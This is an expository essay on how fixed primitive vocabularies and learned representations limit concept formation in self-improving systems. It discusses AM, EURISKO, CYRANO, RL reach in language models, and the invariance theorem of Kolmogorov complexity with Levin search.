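# Learned representations versus fixed primitive vocabularies in self-improving systems

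## What a fixed set of primitives can limit

In artificial intelligence, a primitive is an operation or concept that a system starts with rather than builds. A program that does arithmetic might start with addition and equality, and a program that describes drawings might start with lines and colours. The primitives and the rules for combining them make up the system's base language. Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that use a base language to form new concepts. An early one, Douglas Lenat's AM (1976), built concepts in set theory and number theory from hand-written pieces of LISP code, but soon ran short of useful new concepts. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which learn internal representations from data instead of starting with a hand-written list of concepts. That may free them from AM's difficulty, but the data and the design of the network may also act as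 a different kind of fixed vocabulary that is harder to inspect. This possible limit matters most for systems that improve themselves, because they have to work with whatever concepts they manage to form.

### Building "prime number"

*Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) reviews several ways of writing concepts as programs. In the simplest, a concept is a rule that returns true or false for each object. "Prime number" is a convenient example because it needs few primitives. Suppose a system works with the positive whole numbers, and its primitives are multiplication, equality, the quantifiers "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃), and the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). It has no primitive for the number 1 or for division, but it can define both.

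- x is one: ∀y (x · y = y)
- d divides n: ∃q (d · q = n)
- n is prime: n is not one, and ∀d (d divides n → (d is one ∨ d = n))

Each line is an explicit definition, a new name for an expression that was already available. Anyone can strike out the names and put the expressions back, which leaves a single formula in primitives only:

¬∀y (n · y = y) ∧ ∀d (∃q (d · q = n) → (∀y (d · y = y) ∨ d = n))

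HR, a program by Simon Colton that forms mathematical theories from tables of examples, reaches the concept of a prime number by another route. In *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation*, Llano, Ireland and Pease (2011) show it starting from a table that lists the divisors of each number. One rule counts the divisors (1 has one, 2 and 3 have two, 10 has four). Another keeps the numbers with exactly two divisors, which gives 2, 3, 5 and 7. HR needs only two steps because the starting table already contains the divisors.

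### The loop

In a self-improving loop, a system's outputs change how it produces its next outputs. For a program that forms concepts, the loop has four steps.

```
        +--------------- vocabulary <---------------+
        |                                           |
        v                                           |
   1. generate  -->  2. test  -->  3. judge  -->  4. add
```

The system generates a candidate by combining items from the vocabulary into a formula, such as ∃q (d · q = n). It then tests the candidate on pairs (d, n). The pairs (2, 4) and (3, 6) satisfy the formula, but (2, 3) does not. If the system judges the candidate worth keeping, it adds it to the vocabulary under a name such as "divides", which later rounds can use like any primitive.

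After studying AM, Haase (1987) described much the same cycle in *Discovery Systems* and called it the cycle of discovery. Haase required that the concepts the process produces be usable as its inputs, which is called closure of concept formation. Suppose a program has ten concepts and one rule that combines two at a time. A single pass yields at most 100 new definitions, and without closure the program can go no further. If the new definitions can be reused, the second pass has 110 concepts and 12,100 pairs to try, and the third has about 147 million pairs. Haase describes the growth as exponential in the number of cycles, though with a pairing rule it is faster than that. A program therefore needs closure to keep forming new concepts, and it must be selective because closure soon produces more combinations than it can try. *DreamCoder* (2020), a later system that writes programs, closes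 the cycle by adding abstractions from its own solutions to its language.

How to be selective about adding new symbols is much less settled. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), a survey of programs that learn logical rules from examples, describes a learner that has only the relations "mother" and "father" and must define "grandparent". It could list four cases, from mother's mother to father's father, or it could invent an intermediate relation, which people would call "parent", and define a grandparent as a parent of a parent. Although this invention looks obviously right to a human reader, the survey leaves anyone building such a learner to work out when to invent a symbol, how to do it, and how to judge the symbol's quality.

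### Four limits

A starting vocabulary may limit what a system can express, how briefly it can express it, what its search finds, and what it counts as worth keeping. People often confuse these limits, which causes much of the disagreement about learned representations.

A base language's expressive span is everything it can state, in statements of any length. The small language above can define "prime" but not "two". To see why, suppose we swap the 2s and 3s in every number's prime factorisation, so that 12 = 2 · 2 · 3 becomes 3 · 3 · 2 = 18. The swap preserves products, so if a · b = c, the same equation holds for the swapped numbers. Since formulas in this language concern only products and equality, any formula that is true of 2 is also true of 3. The language cannot define addition either, because it could then define 2 as 1 + 1. No amount of searching or naming can remove these limits,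 but adding one primitive does: the successor operation, which takes each number to the next. With successor the language can define addition, and addition and multiplication together are enough to define every set of numbers that a computer program could recognise.

Languages of that strength are easy to find. Parab points out that two operations, S and K, suffice in principle to build a wide range of concepts. K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs x, y and z, applies x to z and y to z, then applies the first result to the second. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, conclude more generally that a Turing-universal system, one that can express every possible computation, cannot gain theoretical expressive power. They distinguish this from practical expressive power, which is limited by memory and time and can still grow.

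The number language with successor, for example, can express primes and anything else that can be computed, but a system that uses it may still never discover primes.

One obstacle is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a given language. Leaving out brackets, the full formula for "prime" takes 30 symbols, or about 111 bits in an alphabet of thirteen signs. With the names "one" and "divides" available, it takes 16 symbols, or about 63 bits. Defining those names takes seven symbols each, which cancels the saving in symbols the first time they are used. The saving comes from reusing names. For example, "n is the product of two primes" takes 15 symbols if "prime" has a name and 71 without any names. For a learner with a small working memory, length can determine whether a concept is available at all. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most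 five symbols at once. It can't form a concept that needs six primitives until it names two chunks of three primitives each and combines the names. Length also affects what a learner believes. Parab notes that researchers often give shorter expressions a higher prior probability, so a concept with a long description starts out as an unlikely guess.

Reach is the part of the expressive span that a system's search finds within its budget of time and data. There are about 3 × 10³³ strings of 30 symbols over thirteen signs. A machine that checked a billion a second would need some six million times the age of the universe to get through them. Adding the two names cuts the task to about 7 × 10¹⁸ strings of 16 symbols, or roughly two centuries. (Any sensible search skips the ungrammatical strings and does far better than this in both cases, but the gap remains enormous.)

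*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows the same dependence on the starting point. In its environment, FERMAT, a program forms definitions by applying nine fixed rules. Starting from zero, successor and equality, with 60 seconds per run, the program reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. In HR's scheme, primes are one step beyond that function, but Tsoukalas and colleagues report primality only from a richer start that already included multiplication and "divides". Even then, runs found primes late, after accumulating so many other concepts that these got in the way of useful steps involving primes.

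A system also needs a way to judge which concepts are worth keeping, or it may form the right concept and then discard it. One of the scores that HR used, applicability, is the share of known cases that satisfy a concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, "prime" scores 0.25, "even" scores 0.5, and "equal to itself" scores 1, so a program that ranked concepts by applicability alone would put primes well below a triviality. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a language model write and revise the scoring programs, and kept those that led to more finds from a list of 180 items in an introductory number theory textbook. These did much better than HR's scores, but a high-scoring one still overrated "equals" and filled its theories with redundant statements. The scoring programs also have their own base language, a supplied set of functions that measure features of each concept, and the textbook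 list used to select the programs reflects human taste.

### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the network learns features, or patterns, that nobody coded by hand. In an image network, the early layers might detect edges, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Feature learning is the change in these internal features during training.

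A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, developers have the model predict a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, which produces a base model. Typically, reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can often score an attempt by checking the answer.

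### Two answers

On one view, learned representations remove the limit. A network learns its features from data, so they aren't confined to a list of concepts that someone chose, and a system that gathers its own data can keep finding more. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that imitating people can take a system only so far, because human data doesn't yet contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs. They propose that agents learn from experience, meaning data they generate by acting and observing the consequences. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs based on human work and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton extend the argument to the medium of thought, because they doubt that human language is the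 best one and expect that a self-learning system could find others.

The opposing view is that learning moves the limit into the training data and the learner's design. Part of the case for this comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that learning can only choose among hypotheses the learner can already represent. Rule and Piantadosi reject Fodor's larger conclusion that nearly all concepts are innate, but they apply this point to neural networks. The network's structure determines in advance which weight settings are possible, and training selects one of them.

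The rest of the case concerns data. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that a language model inherits its conceptual structure from a corpus that already contains the results of scientific reasoning. It replies to the AI researcher Zahavy, who makes a stronger claim. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), Zahavy holds that language models have mastered generalising from data and are rapidly mastering deduction, but lack a mechanism for producing new axioms. Silver and Sutton warn that without contact with the world, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". In their example, an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics.

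The two views conflict most directly in reinforcement learning. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the standard method cannot produce outputs to which the starting model gave zero probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model normally gives some probability, however tiny, to every string of text. In that sense the definition of any concept is already among its possible outputs, as the definition of "prime" is among the strings of the number language. The dispute is over which outputs the model can reach in practice. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tests this by giving the model the same large number of attempts at each problem before and after training. Training has extended the model's reach if it solves problems on which every earlier attempt failed, but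 has only reshuffled its probabilities if it just needs fewer attempts at problems it could already solve. The paper explains that standard training tends to reshuffle, because a problem with no correct attempt gives the model no success to learn from, and it proposes a curriculum as a solution. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* also reports sustained gains on some difficult coding tasks and plateaus on others, and concludes that the severity of the limit depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

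## How AM formed concepts from LISP code, and why it stopped

Lenat (1976) built AM as a doctoral project at Stanford University to automate the part of mathematics that comes before proof, when someone picks a new idea to define and guesses how it relates to others. The program started with elementary concepts of sets and lists but no concept of number. It wrote small pieces of LISP, ran them on examples and used the results to choose its next task. LISP is a programming language from the late 1950s in which programs are lists, so one program can easily take another apart and change it.

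### Concepts, rules and an agenda

Lenat gave AM 115 concepts, among them sets, lists, equality, union and composition (performing one operation after another). AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots that Lenat called facets. The 25 kinds of facet included a concept's definition, examples, generalizations, algorithms and worth, which was a number from 0 to 1000. Most facets started out blank, and AM filled them in and created new concepts as it ran.

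AM followed about 250 heuristics, which were rules of thumb in the form "if … then …". The "if" part could be almost any quick LISP test, such as Lenat's example of checking whether it is Tuesday. The "then" part could propose a task, create a concept, or add or delete an entry in a facet. Lenat attached each rule to a concept, and AM also applied it to everything more specialized than that concept. According to the thesis chapter *Results* (1976), the rules clustered around the more general concepts. "Any-concept", which covers everything, had 121 rules, "Active" concepts such as operations had 24, and set insertion had none.

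Each task concerned one facet of one concept, such as finding examples of primes, and waited on an agenda until it had the highest priority. A rule that proposed a task had to give a reason with a rating R from 0 to 1000, and several rules could give reasons for the same task. AM combined the ratings with this formula:

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2 × act + 0.3 × facet + 0.5 × concept)

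The quantities in the bracket are the worths of the kind of act (such as filling in or checking), the facet and the concept. AM capped the factor before the bracket at 1. In Lenat's example, the task is to check the examples of primes. Its four reasons are rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, so the factor is 0.648. The worths are 100 for checking, 700 for examples and 800 for primes, so the bracket equals 630 and the priority is 408. AM would then allow the task about 41 seconds of computing and 204 cells of memory.

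Lenat called the formula an ad hoc guess and found that its exact form hardly mattered. The ratings mattered much more. They came from small formulas that he had written by hand for individual rules, and AM could not write new ones. At any moment, AM had about 4,000 blank facets to choose from, and Lenat thought perhaps six of them would typically make a sensible next task. AM carried out only about 200 tasks in a whole run.

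### From equal lists to Goldbach's conjecture

One of AM's early tasks was to find examples of equal lists. It generated random pairs of lists and compared them, and in one case only 2 of 244 pairs matched. This triggered a rule that suggests looking for a less restrictive version of a predicate (a true-or-false test) that is rarely true. The rule rated its reason for the suggestion at three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 3 × 242/2 = 363.

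AM found the less restrictive version by changing LISP code. In simplified form, the definition of equality for lists looks like this:

```
equal(x, y):
   if x or y is empty or a single symbol:
        are x and y the same?
   otherwise:
        equal(first item of x, first item of y)
        and equal(rest of x, rest of y)
```

If we delete the line that compares the first items and let the remaining line call the new procedure, the procedure walks down both lists and checks only that they end together. It therefore tests whether they have the same length, and AM stored this test as "Same-size". If we instead keep the comparison of first items and drop the rest, we get a test of whether two lists begin alike. AM also produced this test, along with some useless variants.

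The next step used an operation called CANONIZE. It takes two relations, one more general than the other, and looks for a function f that converts the general relation into the narrower one:

same-size(x, y) if and only if equal(f(x), f(y))

A function that replaces every item in a list with the symbol T turns both (a b c) and (q 7 q) into (T T T), so lists of the same length become equal. AM worked with bags, which are like lists except that order doesn't matter. It made the bags of T's into a new concept, which Lenat renamed "Numbers". The bag (T T T) represents 3.

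AM had a rule for restricting an existing operation to an interesting new concept, and another for using the same input for two of an operation's arguments. With a few such rules, it soon discovered most of elementary arithmetic.

| What AM did | What the result does | Name from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted bag union to numbers | Pools the T's of two bags | Add2 |
| Restricted bag intersection to numbers | Keeps the T's that two bags share | Minimum |
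| Restricted bag difference to numbers | Removes one bag's T's from another | Subtract |
| Applied "Parallel-join2" to two bags | Replaces each item of one bag with a copy of the other | TIMES |
| Gave addition the same number twice | x + x | Doubling |
| Gave multiplication the same number twice | x · x | Squaring |

The multiplication entry works because replacing both T's of (T T) with copies of (T T T) leaves six T's. AM later reached multiplication by three other routes, including repeated addition. AM gave multiplication a high worth because these definitions agreed despite having nothing obvious in common.

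AM could also invert an operation. Inverting multiplication gives all the ways to write a number as a product of numbers greater than 1. For 18, these are (18), (2 9), (3 6) and (2 3 3). AM composed this inverse with a union operation, and the user renamed the result "Divisors".

A rule about extreme cases then led AM to look for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, one with a single divisor (the number 1), 24 with two and 11 with three. All the numbers with three divisors were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM estimated the chance of a coincidence at less than one in a thousand and raised the interest rating of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then named this concept "Primes". AM had to build the concept of divisors before it could find primes, whereas HR started with divisors.

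AM made conjectures by listing the features of one example and checking whether other examples shared them. From the factorizations of 12 it made 13 guesses, and two of them held for all 26 numbers it had stored. One was that every number has a factorization made up only of primes. When AM collected these prime factorizations, it found exactly one for each number it tried (apart from 0 and 1), the property called unique factorization.

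AM treated sums the same way. The guess that every number is the sum of two primes failed, for instance at 11, so AM collected the numbers for which it held. These included every even number it had except 0 and 2. The general claim, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from the eighteenth century. AM printed a warning that the conjecture would be "cute but useless". A single rule produced this warning, although it sounds like a mathematician's taste. The rule marked a conjecture about primes as useful if it involved multiplication or division, because AM had derived primes from divisors, and Goldbach's conjecture involves addition.

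Some of these discoveries were close to AM's initial state. Haase, who was building a successor to AM at MIT, placed multiplication one syntactic step away and Divisors-Of five, and pointed out that an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. The figure for multiplication is plausible, since AM got it by giving Parallel-join2 bags twice and an operation that returns the second of its two inputs, all of which were among the original concepts. For Haase, AM's achievement was to define numbers and primes and to identify them as interesting. Without a concept of number, multiplication is only a list operation that replaces the items of a bag with copies of another bag.

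### What a run produced

During a run, AM's 115 concepts grew to about 300. Lenat judged about 130 of the new ones acceptable, in the sense that a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen of those significant. Another 60 or 70 were "real losers", such as the set of even primes, whose only member is 2. AM gave the losers about half as many tasks each as the winners, so its ratings helped somewhat in directing its effort. Lenat also counted two moments of great insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection".

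A run took about an hour of processor time and ended when the computer ran out of memory, but AM's work had begun to get worse before then. AM defined exponentiation, found no properties of it and moved on. It identified the whole numbers that have no whole square root but never came close to fractions. Lenat thought AM stopped making progress in number theory because it never mastered a few key concepts, including remainders and greatest common divisors.

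People contributed more to AM than familiar names for its concepts. The user also gave it better algorithms for square roots, factorizations and divisors, because its own were inefficient. Lenat had added some of the heuristics to correct particular problems, and the run he printed task by task was perhaps the best of many. He let AM choose its own tasks in the runs he reported, and estimated that steering it would have made it only two or three times faster. But he wrote that AM's best ideas needed a person to develop them. One was the study of numbers with unusually many divisors, which he at first thought was a waste of time and later worked out by hand.

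The names given to AM's concepts did not change its computation, but they affect how much credit a reader gives AM. Haase argued that AM had produced only bags of a repeated token, and that Lenat, by calling these bags "Numbers", supplied the link to the general idea of lists of equal length.

### Why the discoveries dried up

Lenat's thesis attributes AM's decline to missing heuristics. As AM's concepts moved further from sets and lists, fewer heuristics fitted them closely, and the program had to work on numbers with heuristics meant for objects in general. To keep going, it would have had to write heuristics for its new concepts. Lenat hadn't foreseen that need, and because the "if" part of a heuristic could contain almost any LISP test, AM had trouble analysing the ones it already had. More fundamentally, he thought heuristics are rarely more than "compiled hindsight", so it is hard to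 write good ones for a subject before exploring it.

To remedy this, Lenat tried to make heuristics another subject for AM to explore. This was much harder than he expected, and it changed his view of why AM had worked. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's success to the match between its subject, mathematics, and its language, LISP. LISP has mathematical roots, so a small change to the LISP definition of a mathematical concept often gives another sensible concept. For example, deleting one line from the definition of equality produced the concept of having the same length.

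Heuristics written in LISP have no such match. For example, AM's rule for predicates that rarely come out true proposes less restrictive versions of them. Without the condition that successes must be rare, the rule is still valid LISP, but it applies to almost every predicate that has ever succeeded and would flood the agenda. So AM was short of heuristics, and its method of making concepts was a poor way to make more. The match may have weakened within mathematics too. A definition that involves primes is much longer, when written out in full, than the one for equal lists, so a random change has more places to go wrong.

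Haase accepted this account but added the requirement of closure. Some of AM's rules met it. For example, AM could intersect two concepts and then intersect the result with a third. CANONIZE did not meet it, although Lenat had described the rule in general terms. Haase found that it recognized only a handful of relations between lists, those produced by simple changes such as reordering, adding or deleting items. Once it had reduced lists to bags of identical T's, it could find no further structure in them, and AM used it only once.

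Same-size sorts lists into classes by length, but AM kept only one representative of each class. Haase thought it had also thrown away the most useful part of the discovery, the classes themselves. A program that recorded them could look for ways to sort numbers into classes too. Haase's example is modular arithmetic, in which 1, 4 and 7 might count as equivalent because each leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.

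Closure helps explain why AM never made a second leap like the one from lists to numbers, but not why AM also produced so many poor concepts with rules that did satisfy closure. Late in the printed run, AM composed the composition operation with itself, which produced new operations that it could compose again. Very few of the many resulting combinations were useful. Haase recognized this problem and wrote that a program with closure would still need to revise its heuristics as its concepts changed.

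These explanations are hard to test from the published record. Lenat's thesis gives most of the heuristics in condensed English, but AM made its concepts with the LISP code behind them. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AI research relied on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content was often unclear. They used AM as their example because they found its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

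Lenat agreed that the field needed better standards of reporting but defended the program. He said that the control structure worked as the thesis described it, and that the missing detail was in the rules. The thesis lists 242 rules, but he had often coded several as one block, so by another count AM had about 150, some very large. The passages his critics found obscure dealt with how AM wrote and tested tiny LISP programs, which he considered a basic source of its power. Lenat and Brown develop the same point in their emphasis on representation. As a partial check, an early prototype of Haase's own program, based on the published reports and conversations with Lenat, reproduced about half of AM's reported performance.

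### Reach and judgement

Given enough memory, a LISP program can compute anything that any computer can, so AM could have represented remainders, greatest common divisors and fractions from its first task. It was limited by its search, which never reached these concepts, and by how it chose what to explore, since it spent so much of its time on unproductive concepts.

Lenat's own experiments support the same conclusion, since he kept the language fixed and changed only how AM searched. In one, AM picked at random from the top 20 tasks on its agenda and took about three times as long to make each major discovery. In a harsher test, Lenat gave every starting concept the same worth, kept even the least promising tasks on the agenda and had AM pick from all of them at random, which slowed progress at least a hundredfold.

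Removing a single concept could do even more damage. Without equality, AM never reached numbers and explored dull variations of lists and sets. It never rebuilt equality either, although the definition takes only a few lines of LISP. Lenat also spent about twenty hours designing and adding basic concepts from plane geometry, such as point, line, angle and triangle, with no new heuristics. AM then defined congruent and similar triangles, along with a relation between triangles that has no common name. LISP could already express all of this, so the new primitives helped AM reach more concepts without expanding the range it could express.

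Extra computing time would have helped only up to a point, because AM could make only the moves its heuristics generated. In many other search programs, a basic procedure generates every legal move and the heuristics rule some of them out, so removing a heuristic widens the search. In AM, if no sequence of heuristics led to a concept, the program would never reach it, however long it ran. Lenat thought AM could not have developed geometry, for example, from its original concepts.

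The choice of primitives also matters for later systems such as DreamCoder, which started one of its experiments from a similar set of early LISP operations.

### EURISKO

Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 as a program that would discover heuristics as well as concepts. Lenat (1983) set out the underlying model of theory formation, in which new heuristics emerge by discovery just as new objects and operations do. His companion paper, *EURISKO*, describes the program and explains why AM's methods were not enough. When he applied the kinds of LISP changes that AM used to useful heuristics, the new rules were almost always useless, and often worse than useless.

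Lenat's solution was a new base language for heuristics. It divided each rule, previously a single block of LISP, into dozens of slots for different kinds of conditions, actions and descriptions. One slot held a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant, and another held a slower test of whether it really was. A small change now affected an identifiable part of the rule and usually produced a meaningful variant. EURISKO, the program that used this language, could also check the slots against each other. Many times, it detected and corrected a new rule whose quick test took longer than its slow one.

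AM's set of facets was fixed, and Lenat's thesis listed the assumption that it would never need to change among the program's "convenient falsehoods". In EURISKO, each kind of slot had its own record, so the slots themselves became concepts that the program could examine and add to. The record for "IsA", the slot for the classes a thing belongs to, included the fact that its inverse was "Examples", so adding an entry to one slot automatically added the matching entry to the other.

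A new slot could be a simple combination of old ones. "AllIsAs", for example, takes the classes in a concept's IsA slot and adds their generalizations, then the generalizations of those, and so on. For set union it returns six classes, from "set operation" up to "anything". A rule could use AllIsAs as if it were an original slot.

Lenat reported that EURISKO discovered some powerful concepts, designs and heuristics. It worked in eight areas, including number theory, LISP programming, three-dimensional computer chips, the design of naval fleets for the game Traveller, and the discovery of new heuristics and slots. Its best-known success came in 1981, when Lenat won a national Traveller tournament with a fleet developed with EURISKO.

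That victory involved a lot of human selection. Lenat reviewed the program's output about every twelve hours of running time, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and thought neither could have won alone. His judgement also shaped the base language, which he said suited heuristics partly by design and partly through evolution. Lenat had stored EURISKO's control procedures as concepts so that the program could improve them, but every attempt to let it do so produced bugs.

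### CYRANO

Haase's program CYRANO reimplemented EURISKO to address closure directly. EURISKO used heuristics about heuristics to help adapt its rules to new concepts, whereas Haase wanted the base language to guarantee that CYRANO could work on whatever it created. He therefore represented every concept as a type, or class of things, in a lattice that shows which types include which others. CYRANO made new types by combining old ones, for example by taking the intersection or union of two types, and added each new type to the lattice, where later steps could use it.

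CYRANO replaces CANONIZE with a partition operation. Given the relation Same-size, this operation assigns each list to a class of lists with the same length. These classes are ordinary types, so the program can study and combine them. The design also carries operations over from the lists to the classes. Joining a list of two items to a list of three gives a list of five, so joining lists becomes addition on the classes. AM had kept a bag of T's and left a person to explain what it stood for. CYRANO would instead have the class of all lists of a given length.

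Human judgement could still enter through the primitives. In one of Haase's sample definitions, a musical chord is harmonious if the user answers yes to the question "harmonious?". The language can combine that type with others as freely as if the program tested for harmony itself.

CYRANO's results were modest. The prototype that reproduced about half of AM's reported performance stayed close to EURISKO's design, and Haase drew his ideas about closure from building it. The version based on those ideas was still under development when he described it. In 1986 he reported that CYRANO could get from set theory to numbers and various operations on them, but it had not yet reached the further steps he hoped for, such as modular arithmetic and fractions.

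Choosing among the new concepts also remained difficult. CYRANO tried each proposed partition on a random sample and rejected it if the classes were so large and overlapping that they distinguished very little. Haase described his other pruning ideas as speculation, and wrote in 1987 that the program had not advanced far enough to show which abstractions to discard.

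## How much the choice of primitives costs: the invariance theorem

AM got as far as it did partly because many mathematical concepts are short to write in LISP. Another language would have made other concepts short. The invariance theorem gives a general answer to how much a set of primitives can help or hurt. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived independently at the ideas behind it in the 1960s. If two languages can each imitate every other language, an object's shortest descriptions in the two differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object, though that number can be very large.

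### The theorem and its proof

Let U be a machine that takes a string of bits as its program and prints another string. ("Machine" here covers any programming language together with the software that runs it.) The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on U is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the number of bits in the program p, and U is the reference machine. For the concept "prime", let x be a list with one bit for each number from 1 to 1,000, where primes get a 1 and all other numbers get a 0. The list begins 0110101. Copying it out takes 1,000 bits, but a program that tests each number in turn can be much shorter. No algorithm can compute K_U(x) for every x, so in practice people have only upper bounds, which are the lengths of the programs they have found.

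The theorem needs U to be universal. This means that for every machine V there is a string v such that U(vp) = V(p) for every program p. The string v is an interpreter for V, written for U. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, trace this definition to Solomonoff, who called v the "translation instructions". The theorem then reads as follows. If U is universal and V is any machine, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

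K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

To prove it, let p be a shortest program for x on V, so that |p| = K_V(x). Give U the string vp, the interpreter followed by the program. U then prints x, so its shortest program for x is no longer than |v| + K_V(x). The interpreter depends on the two machines but not on x, so c = |v| works for every string.

(U must be able to tell where v stops and p starts. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a simple code that solves this, which writes one zero for each bit of v, then a 1, then v itself.)

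If V is also universal, the argument works in both directions, and the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explains that this is why people commonly leave out the U and speak of "the" Kolmogorov complexity of a string.

### How large the constant is

Kolmogorov expected the complexities measured by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and noted that this would leave the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. The difference matters more for concepts, which have much shorter descriptions than novels. The full formula for "prime" in the number language took about 111 bits, so a difference of a few hundred bits would be larger than the formula itself. Leonid Levin, who developed much of the early theory, wanted a smaller constant because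 complexity often appears as an exponent, where only tens of bits are tolerable. He proposed a specific machine that he thought might achieve this, but Bauwens and colleagues believe that nobody has made essential use of it since.

John Tromp fitted a universal machine into 425 bits of combinatory logic, which builds everything from operations such as S and K. A basic inequality about the complexity of pairs still has a constant of 1,876 bits on his machine. For everyday programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal could once fit into several kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. That is roughly 90 to 900 times the length of "prime".

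These figures are upper bounds, though. A programmer can define primes directly in Pascal without first writing a LISP interpreter, and the definition may be only slightly longer than the LISP version. The theorem limits the gap to the length of the interpreter, but it doesn't determine how large the gap will be for a particular concept.

The gap can also be made arbitrarily large. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) takes a sensible universal machine and a string of a million random coin tosses, which almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. A second machine prints this string when its program is the single bit 0. If the program begins with a 1, the second machine passes the remaining bits to the first. The second machine is also universal, and every other string needs at most one more bit on it than on the first machine. But the complexity of the random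 string drops from about a million bits to one. In terms of concept formation, the second machine has the random string as an added, extremely specific primitive.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that the gap per symbol between two fixed machines' description lengths shrinks towards zero as strings get longer, but can be any size if we choose the machines after fixing the string. The second result applies to a designer choosing primitives for particular concepts, because the concepts are fixed before the primitives.

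### What extra bits do to a search

Suppose a system looks for a concept by trying programs in order of length, and the concept takes 20 bits in one language and 60 in another. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so the second search is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as large.

| Length of the shortest definition | Programs of that length | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 1 millisecond |
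| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |

A gap of 40 bits is small by the standards of the last section, less than a tenth of Tromp's 425-bit machine.

A search that tries programs strictly in order of length can also get stuck, because some programs never stop. Levin search avoids this by running all programs side by side and giving each program of length l a share 2^(−l) of the computing time. As *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* explains, if a program of length l solves the problem and its answer can be checked, the search finishes within about 2^l times the time needed to run that program and check the result. One extra bit of length therefore raises this bound as much as doubling the running time would, and 40 extra bits raise it about a trillionfold.

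On large enough problems, Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor, because 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) attributes the method's limited practical use to this "huge multiplicative constant". The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* credits the first practical versions to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who chose the programming language carefully, ordered problems by increasing difficulty and reused subroutines from the easier ones.

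Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves that a large class of search methods can't always avoid testing exponentially many candidate programs. The result covers any method that learns about a candidate only from its score, meaning how much of the target it reproduces. This includes evolutionary search and Levin search. If several choices in a program must all change before the score does, the score can't guide the search toward the right combination. With 53 alternatives for each choice and five choices that must change together, the worst case is about 418 million candidates.

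A better representation can reduce this work, but Silva shows that each bit of structure built into it removes at most one bit of search. The proof assumes, among other things, that only an exact match earns any score and that only one program produces the target. Under those conditions, primitives that save 40 bits of search contain at least 40 bits of knowledge about the answer, which somebody or something had to supply. Many real problems are easier than this worst case because partly correct programs earn partial credit. Silva's own system, OMNIS, also works out parts of a program directly from the data, which is fast but misses programs that don't fit its methods. It recovered programs for 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences, many of which were duplicates. Of the 2,095 distinct targets, it succeeded on 606.

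### Languages the theorem does not cover

The proof works only if U can run an interpreter for V. The small language for numbers with only multiplication and equality can't do that. It can't define "two", so no constant will make up the difference between it and a language that can.

A restricted language that can describe every string may still need longer descriptions than another language, with no upper bound on the difference. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, compares a machine that copies its input with one that prints zeros forever. The copying machine can print any string, but it needs n bits of input to print n zeros, while the other machine needs none, so the gap grows with n.

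Even the ability to carry out every computation doesn't guarantee a bounded gap. A universal machine could be modified to accept a program only if every bit appears twice. It could still compute everything, but all its programs would be twice as long, so the gap would again grow without limit. The definition of universality excludes this machine because no fixed interpreter, placed before V's programs, lets it run them unchanged.

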